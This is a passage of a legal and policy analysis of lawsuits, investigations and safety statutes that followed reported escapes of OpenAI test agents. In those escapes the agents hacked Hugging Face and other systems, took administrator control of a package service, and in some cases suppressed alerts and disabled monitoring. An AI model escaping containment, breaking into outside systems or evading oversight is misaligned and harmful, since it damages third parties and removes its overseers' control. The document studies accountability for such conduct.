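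The allegation about employees seems more promising. Staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, and LASST says that agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package service on June 26, eleven days before OpenAI resumed the evaluations. LASST can argue that whoever resumed the evaluations knew the agents would break into whatever they could reach. OpenAI can reply that the package service was its own system, and that knowing about a break-in there is different from knowing agents would attack another company.

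Proving willful blindness may not be much easier. In federal cases, it means the defendant thought a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. California's courts may use a somewhat different test, but simply failing to follow up on a warning would probably not be enough.

Internal messages could change this assessment. Independent researchers have linked OpenAI agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. If messages show that anyone at the company knew at the time that its agents were attacking outsiders, LASST would have a much better argument that OpenAI knew what would happen when the tests resumed.

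### What a win would require of OpenAI

LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, either directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI already has to obey the rule in the proposed injunction, and judges are often reluctant to issue orders that only repeat the law. Because the order includes the word "knowingly," another accidental escape might not violate it. Its main advantage would be speed, since LASST could enforce it without a new lawsuit.

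The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also asks the court to prohibit unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public and to require changes to what it calls unsafe development practices. These requests could affect internal safety much more. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of switching off the classifiers that restrict dangerous hacking and then failing to supervise the agents carefully. If the court agreed, it could, for example, forbid tests without these classifiers on any system with a possible route to the internet, or require staff to stop every test after an agent escapes.

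An injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what it must do, so the judge would have to choose particular safeguards without any settled industry practice to consult. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit was wary of holding back a new technology, saying that banning Perplexity's agent from Amazon would "needlessly limit development," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But a judge may worry less about slowing down tests that put outsiders at risk.

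### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress could avoid much of the argument about intent by changing the offense. On October 1, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, their bill on hacking by agents. Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on agents they knew or should have known could hack, MeriTalk reports. Operators would be liable under provisions of the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.

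The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block companies from committing or attempting these offenses.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is essentially the question in a negligence case, except that OpenAI could be convicted of a crime. MeriTalk's description does not limit the developer's duty to released models. A lab also could not avoid the duty by refusing to test for hacking ability, since the duty covers what the lab had reason to know.

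Hawley has said he aims to punish "reckless" design, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But the developer standard looks closer to ordinary negligence, which criminal law seldom punishes except when someone dies. A court might demand stronger proof of fault before sending anyone to prison. The operator standard is also odd, because a tool cannot be reckless, so judges would probably ask whether the company was reckless in running it.

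The bill builds on the CFAA, so that law's existing sentences would presumably apply to at least some violations. The maximum sentence for recklessly causing damage is generally five years for a first offense. In civil suits over AI agents, the developer rule would reverse Congress's 2001 decision to keep negligent software design out of the CFAA.

The bill would also affect ordinary businesses that run agents. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can determine who ultimately pays the damages, but they cannot transfer a developer's criminal liability to its customer.

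Hawley predicted that if developers knew they would be liable, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. Most other Republicans on his subcommittee were more concerned about competition with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Slabe proposes a crime of failing to prevent serious harm, which would also remove the need to prove intent.

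### Charging executives as well as companies

Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time." Some plaintiffs already want to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable under existing civil law. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a California man sues both Altman and the company for product liability and negligence. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct." LASST did not name Altman. No court appears to have found him liable.

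To hold an executive personally liable in a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the executive took part in, directed or authorized the wrongful conduct. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would need to prove the executive's own intent. OpenAI's claim that its leaders did not know about the agents' message board could therefore protect those leaders personally, even though it does little to help the company in a negligence case. This gives executives a legal reason not to ask too many questions about their tests.

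Food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He was fined $250, but later executives have gone to jail under the same rule. The CFAA has no equivalent, so Congress would have to create one for AI labs.

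When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who took the risk may have left by then. The maximum federal fine for a company's felony is usually $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The company or its insurer can often cover an executive's damages and legal fees, but the executive must serve any prison sentence personally.

In the earlier example, the lab chose not to delay a release because the delay would have cost more than it saved in expected damages. The executive who approved the release might decide differently if an accident could lead to prison, even if the chance was small. For the same reason, personal liability can make executives too cautious. They might cancel a useful hacking test because they would bear the risk while the public received most of the benefit.

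If prosecutors have to prove knowledge, the easiest people to convict may be the engineers and on-call staff who saw the alerts, because senior leaders often know less about a particular test. A rule like the one in *Park* would let prosecutors charge an executive who had the authority to stop the tests, without proving knowledge.

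## Suits and investigations by states and the Federal Trade Commission

No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier lab over what its agents did. State officials have turned to civil consumer-protection law, which does not require them to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. OpenAI is the first company California has sued over these incidents, according to The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity*, although other labs have disclosed similar ones.

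### California's deception claim

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties whom the state can identify later. California's main claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute LASST also uses, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, such as a hacking law. To decide whether a practice is unfair, courts often weigh its harm against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the state need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

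In the deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised the public it would test its models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside. The state alleges that OpenAI instead deliberately tested experimental models without the protections it builds into public ones, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

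Removing a model's safeguards is not deceptive in itself, since a lab can do so to measure what the model can do and still keep the test under strict control. The state's case is stronger on oversight, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack and the company took a week to learn whom its agents had attacked.

OpenAI could reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that they described goals. It would have more trouble arguing that consumer law does not cover statements about internal operations. In 2002, California's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Shoppers could not inspect those factories, much as OpenAI's customers cannot inspect its test environments. Nike settled before any court decided whether its statements were false.

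So far OpenAI has answered mainly through the press. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman Drew Pusateri listed the technical and independent reports it has published, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also complained that the state had singled OpenAI out, which would be a weak defense in court because a regulator can usually choose which offender to sue first.

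No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

### Testing as a public nuisance

California also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Traditional examples of public nuisances are a blocked road and a polluted river. Under California law, a public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At a press conference, Bonta mentioned power grids, hospitals and banks.

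The victims so far are particular organizations, and OpenAI's agents are not known to have shut down a power grid or a hospital. Courts distinguish a right that the public holds in common, such as the use of a river, from a right that many people each hold separately, such as the right not to be robbed. OpenAI could argue that a break-in violates only the victim's own rights. California's best reply is probably to point to the attacks it alleges on databases of code that "powers countless applications." Someone who tampers with such a database endangers everyone who installs software from it, which is closer to polluting a river.

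The state must also show that the danger continues, because the claim is meant to end it. OpenAI says it has strengthened its test environments since July. The Associated Press reports that California responds by citing two later OpenAI publications. In the first, from early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The second, published a month later, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

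California's courts have been fairly open to this kind of claim. In a lead paint case, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe, because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. An appeals court reduced the number of homes covered in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million two years later. That history may explain why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards.

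Opioid makers had more success against nuisance claims. In 2021, a judge in Orange County, California, rejected such claims against several of them, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson. The Oklahoma court objected to holding a manufacturer liable for a product long after selling it. OpenAI cannot use that argument about its tests, because it was running the agents itself when they broke out, much as a factory owner is running the factory when it pollutes.

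### What a win would cost OpenAI

California wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Suppose the court treated every one of 80 losses of control as a violation by both the foundation and the company:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

This count is generous because OpenAI reported these cases itself and some may not have broken any law. Even so, $400,000 is trivial for OpenAI. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that the company's annual recurring revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $400,000 about every ten minutes. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put the figure near $70 billion, a rate at which OpenAI would take in $400,000 about every three minutes.

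But when a company misleads the public, California courts can count violations by how many people its statements reached instead of by incident. In 2020, a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted individual communications, such as brochures and instructions, and charged $1,250 for each. In 2022, an appeals court struck out the penalties for sales conversations because nobody had proved what the salespeople said, which left 241,630 violations and a penalty of $302 million.

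The same method could change OpenAI's penalty enormously. The numbers of people in this table are invented.

| What the court counts | Violations by two defendants | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80 losses of control | 160 | $400,000 |
| 10,000 people misled | 20,000 | $50 million |
| 1 million people misled | 2 million | $5 billion |

The higher figures would be hard to reach. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but probably few have read about OpenAI's sandboxes, and the state would need evidence of how many did. The judge must also consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and what the defendant can afford. The constitution also forbids excessive fines.

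A penalty charged per reader also makes a widely read false promise very expensive, but it adds nothing for a dangerous test that the lab never described. A lab could therefore avoid the penalty either by running better tests or by making fewer promises.

Surrendering profits could matter more than paying penalties, because it isn't limited to a fixed sum per violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California asks OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The invented lab in the earlier example saved $50 million by skipping a containment upgrade. A $400,000 penalty would not change its decision, but giving up the $50 million would remove the gain. If the lab expected to be caught only half the time, though, it would still do better on average by skipping the upgrade, unless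 it also had to pay damages or a penalty.

OpenAI's profit from unsafe tests would be hard to measure because the tests bring in no money directly. The state would have to link them to sales of a released model such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has named as one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI has also spent more than it earned for much of its history, so it could argue that it made no profit to give up.

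An injunction avoids this accounting problem and is the remedy most likely to affect OpenAI's internal practices. The one California wants would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge could go further and forbid certain tests until an outside expert has checked the containment. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost the lab $200 million, so even a short halt to testing could cost far more than the penalty for 80 incidents. The statute's fine for intentionally violating an injunction is at most $6,000, though each day of a continuing violation counts separately, and the judge can also hold the company in contempt.

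California might not have to wait for a trial, because it can ask for a preliminary injunction. If a statute specifically allows an injunction and a public official shows that the state will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could then try to prove the opposite.

California also has financial reasons not to press OpenAI too hard. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that found the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but the state might be more willing to accept a settlement that leaves OpenAI's testing schedule mostly intact because of this money.

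### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer-protection agency. It enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," which covers most businesses in the country. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

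- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has long used both parts of the ban against companies with poor data security. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could treat weak security as unfair, in a case it brought against the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' card details. OpenAI's failure was different because the company did not contain its own agents, and their main victim was a business rather than consumers.

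The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers. It could also focus on Hugging Face's users, who could not have avoided OpenAI's test. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which may be too little to count as substantial injury. A deception case over what OpenAI and Anthropic told their own paying customers seems easier.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The News International, drawing on reporting by Axios, says each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (*OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and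 consumer harms*). The FTC reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath and send demands to other organizations. It does not appear to have sued either company or announced a settlement since.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money, leaving a slower procedure that applies mostly to dishonest or fraudulent conduct. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation, but only if the company has broken a specific FTC rule or an existing order. The threat of a federal fine is therefore weak for a lab with no FTC order against it.

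The FTC's more useful tool is the consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, typically for 20 years and usually without admitting wrongdoing. In 2025, for example, the FTC settled with GoDaddy, a web-hosting company it had accused of lax security and of misleading customers about it. GoDaddy paid no fine, but it had to stop misrepresenting its security, set up a full security program and hire an independent assessor to review the program every two years.

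A similar order against a lab could require a written containment program, an outside assessor with access to test logs, and prompt reports to the FTC whenever an agent escapes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI and could examine only the questions the company had agreed to. An assessor under an FTC order would return for two decades and work from a list the FTC had approved. The lab would also face penalties for breaking the order. At $50,000 each, 80 violations would cost about $4 million, and the FTC can count each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation. In 2019 it obtained $5 billion from Facebook because the company had broken an earlier order.

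But the FTC would have to specify what a lab must do. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable security without spelling out what that involved. In an order for a lab, the FTC would have to choose between detailed duties that might soon be outdated and broad ones that a court might not enforce. A company under an order also normally picks and pays its own assessor, even if the FTC has to approve the choice.

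The FTC can also drop its own orders. In December 2025, it set aside a year-old order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told the agency to review orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems more willing to act on AI agents. The News International reports that he suggested developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. But he also sits on a White House AI task force that seems aimed more at US industry leadership than at regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

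### Other governments' suits and a request to halt development

Most other government suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT tells its users. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum.

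In mid-October, eight states sued OpenAI together under consumer-protection laws. According to the Associated Press, they allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product. Like *Raine*, these cases concern a released product, so they put little pressure on labs to change how they contain their tests.

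The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times. If the province wins, labs will have a strong reason to decide in advance which staff can contact the police and when. A duty to report dangerous users would not necessarily cover a lab's own agents.

On November 12, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They want a court to suspend further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control the systems they create, as reported in Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

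The plaintiffs will have a hard time getting an order that stops four companies from developing AI. Private groups generally have to show some injury of their own, and judges try to make an injunction no broader than the violation they have found. A court that found unsafe testing would be far more likely to require better containment than to halt development.

Unlike the other suits, this one takes the race between labs into account. An order binding all four companies would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. It would not bind Meta or the Chinese labs, so the four companies could still argue that the court was helping those labs take the lead.

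### Getting information out of a lab

Legal action can affect a lab before anyone wins, because officials and plaintiffs can demand information that the company would not volunteer. Xinhua reports that, according to California, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The public learned of the more than 50 others only because a state investigated.

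Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," which makes the rest sound comparable, but little is publicly known about them. The total could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden internal service as well as agents that attacked another organization, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of each there were. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe, according to Myrow in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. California points to an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

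The state and the company also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. California alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have given those briefings and still withheld documents the investigators needed.

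Suing gave California stronger tools for getting evidence. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other its evidence, the state can demand internal messages and test logs, send written questions, and question employees under oath. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it for disobeying. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened and court-ordered safeguards.

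Much of what discovery produces may never become public. Companies usually get a protective order covering trade secrets, and OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping some details of its security confidential, since they could help hackers. Documents used at trial or filed with important motions are harder to keep secret, but most cases settle before trial. A state can make disclosure a condition of settling, as Minnesota did in 1998, when cigarette companies agreed to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public.

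The FTC's demands are even less likely to inform the public, because its investigations are confidential. But they could inform more people inside the company. To answer 50 pages of questions about safety incidents, a lab's lawyers have to ask the engineers what happened, and someone senior has to approve the answers. After that, a company could hardly say, as OpenAI says about the message board, that its leaders had not known about an incident.

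Myrow also reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. A company that expects a lawsuit must already keep relevant evidence, and a written demand makes it very hard for the company to claim it didn't expect one. If OpenAI then deleted the agents' reasoning text or staff messages, a judge could fine it or tell the jury to assume the missing records would have hurt its case. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which could include OpenAI's staff.

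### When candor becomes evidence

The same process gives a lab a reason to create and publish less information. California's suit relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures: its August report, its count of lost agents, its October statement about disabled monitoring and its November research. A lawyer at a rival lab could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would be better off if it had written less down.

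Something similar has happened after ordinary data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that companies often have outside lawyers direct the investigation to keep its findings confidential, and that those lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report or recommending fixes in writing. The people responsible for security then learn less from the breach. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its own breach, which gave lawyers another reason to avoid written reports.

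This could hurt labs more than other companies. They are still trying to understand why agents escape, and the most informative evidence is what the agents wrote while escaping. An engineer who avoids writing "the agents are attacking someone" in a company chat also makes it less likely that a colleague will stop the test.

OpenAI has so far continued to disclose safety information. It published both the statement about disabled monitoring and the research on supervision after the state served its subpoena on September 30. This offers limited reassurance because it covers only about six weeks at one company, and OpenAI may have prepared both publications before the subpoena. The publications also don't show what staff may have stopped writing in messages.

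A lab also cannot easily avoid legal scrutiny by keeping fewer records. It needs logs to train and debug its models, and its agents produce reasoning text regardless of what its lawyers advise. Partial disclosure is risky too, since California cites the difference between the 27 public incidents and the 80 private ones to argue that OpenAI has not been open. If a lab said nothing about its tests, there would be less to call deceptive, but customers might trust its models less.

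California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. OpenAI can therefore rebuild its sandbox without giving the state evidence of negligence. The rule does not clearly protect a report explaining why the old sandbox failed, although that report is what other labs would learn from.

Lawmakers could extend the protection. Federal law bars plaintiffs in aviation damages suits from using National Transportation Safety Board accident reports, though they can still prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would let labs report an escape frankly to a public body without plaintiffs using the report against them in court, but labs could still be held liable for the harm.

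Prosecutors and judges can do something similar without new legislation by seeking and imposing smaller penalties for incidents that a lab reports promptly than for those it conceals. California's judges already have to consider how deliberate a violation was when they set a penalty. If OpenAI settles or loses, other labs will look at which incidents cost it the most. If the 27 incidents it disclosed cost it as much as the ones it didn't, the other labs' lawyers will have little reason to recommend disclosing their own.

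## Safety statutes with fines, and the case for relying on lawsuits instead

Lawmakers can require disclosure, so that it no longer depends on what a lab's lawyers recommend. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report certain incidents, and the European Union has comparable rules. Officials enforcing the state laws don't have to wait for an accident or prove that a lab was careless. The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

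### What California requires inside a lab

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the company never releases the model. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

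Each of these large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists ten topics for it, including several that concern work before release:

- how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight.

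A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

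The law does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test counts. A lab could argue that running an agent in a sandbox is part of developing it, and that internal use means giving it real work, such as writing code for staff. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions development, so a lab can't ignore tests altogether in its framework, but it might leave them out of its quarterly summaries.

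OpenAI apparently sees a gap here too. In August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

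SB 53 also affects who inside a lab learns about a problem. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can take serious concerns to the Attorney General, and the lab may not punish them for it. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share what they report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer worried about the agents' message board in May could have used this channel to reach OpenAI's leaders, though a quarterly report might have arrived after the attack. The engineer would also have needed to believe that the message board pointed to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

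### Why the July attack may not count as an incident

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
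- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the known losses are far below $1 billion, so deception is the remaining ground for requiring a report. OpenAI could argue that its agents got around its controls without deceiving anyone. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but that exception would be a weaker defense because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. These doubts help explain why Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

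In October, OpenAI disclosed that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, which seems closer to the definition. If any agent did this deceptively and in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it. The public might not know about such a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year, beginning in 2027.

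An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments to the bill that narrowed the definition of some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, made assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped its liability provisions.

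### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in May 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also has a 72-hour deadline, which according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* starts when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A lab could therefore miss the deadline without ever deciding that it had an incident. This could matter at a company like OpenAI, where staff saw several warning signs before anyone put them together.

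Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, and the developer must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to state officials. The requirements for audits, frameworks and incident reports take effect on January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk takes effect a year earlier.

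The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate and secure them, reduce the serious risks they pose, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules intentionally or negligently.

The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but a company that sells a powerful model in Europe must also address risks that stem from the model's development. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case over GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has released, than over the research models that took part in the July attack. Either way, the attack happened before the Commission gained its power to fine.

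| Law | Internal practices it reaches | Models that stay inside the lab | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, security of unreleased models, incident reports, whistleblowing | Covers internal use; unclear for some tests | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, security, incident reports | Similar to California | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.015% |
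| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | Safety framework, security, incident reports, whistleblowing, yearly audit | Similar to California | State Attorney General | $3 million | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Mostly excludes models that never reach the market | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

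The last column uses the $20 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI passed in 2025. OpenAI's actual revenue that year was probably lower, because recurring revenue projects the latest sales over a full year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes and $3 million in under 90 minutes. The EU maximum would be about $600 million, or 11 days of revenue.

The hypothetical lab in the earlier example was deciding whether to spend $50 million on a containment upgrade. A single $1 million fine would not change its decision. If it risked a $600 million fine for skipping the upgrade, it would buy the upgrade if it thought the chance of having to pay was above about 8%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the fine would not apply to a test that the EU Act excludes.

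### Fining a lab for breaking its own promises

Under SB 53, a lab writes its own rules in its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if the lab breaks them. A court then compares what the lab wrote with what it did, which is much easier than working out what a reasonable lab would have done. The statute does not specify how to build a sandbox or when to stop a test, so the state does not need to know more about AI safety than the lab does.

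*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government ways to check it. The aim is largely to produce evidence for later laws, since rules written now might quickly become outdated. According to the report, one of the main choices California still has to make is how detailed a framework must be.

That choice matters because a lab can avoid breaking its promises by making weaker ones. Suppose the invented lab promises in its framework to install the $50 million upgrade before testing hacking agents. If it runs the tests without the upgrade, it owes up to $1 million per violation, so keeping the promise is cheaper only if a court counts more than 50 violations, and the law does not specify how to count them. The lab could instead write that it uses "containment appropriate to the risk." The Attorney General would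 then have to prove that the containment was inappropriate, which is also the hardest thing to prove in a negligence case.

A lab can also weaken a promise it has already made. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a commitment, run a test the old version prohibited, and publish its justification afterward.

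There are some limits on a lab's freedom to remove promises from its safety framework. Under SB 53, the framework must address all ten required topics, and a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Competitors, customers and journalists can also see when a lab removes a promise. SB 53 leaves negligence law in place.

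Illinois's audits would make it harder for a lab to break its safety commitments secretly, but they check compliance with the lab's own framework, so a lab that commits to very little should pass easily. TechNet, a technology trade group, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both concerns arise because no one has settled what a good framework contains.

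### Enforcement so far

No state appears to have fined a lab under these laws. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, but the penalty reported in the state's suit against OpenAI is $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, not the $1 million under SB 53.

A penalty 400 times higher would normally attract a prosecutor, but the state may have doubted that the attack was a critical safety incident, or that OpenAI had broken a specific promise in its framework. The state could still find a violation. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, and the Attorney General's office says it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

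Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting information from a company, and can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. It can also demand access to a model, or require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. These cases tend to be slow. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The Commission would probably still be gathering evidence in a case that began when the AI Act's fines became available.

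### The AI Kill Switch Act

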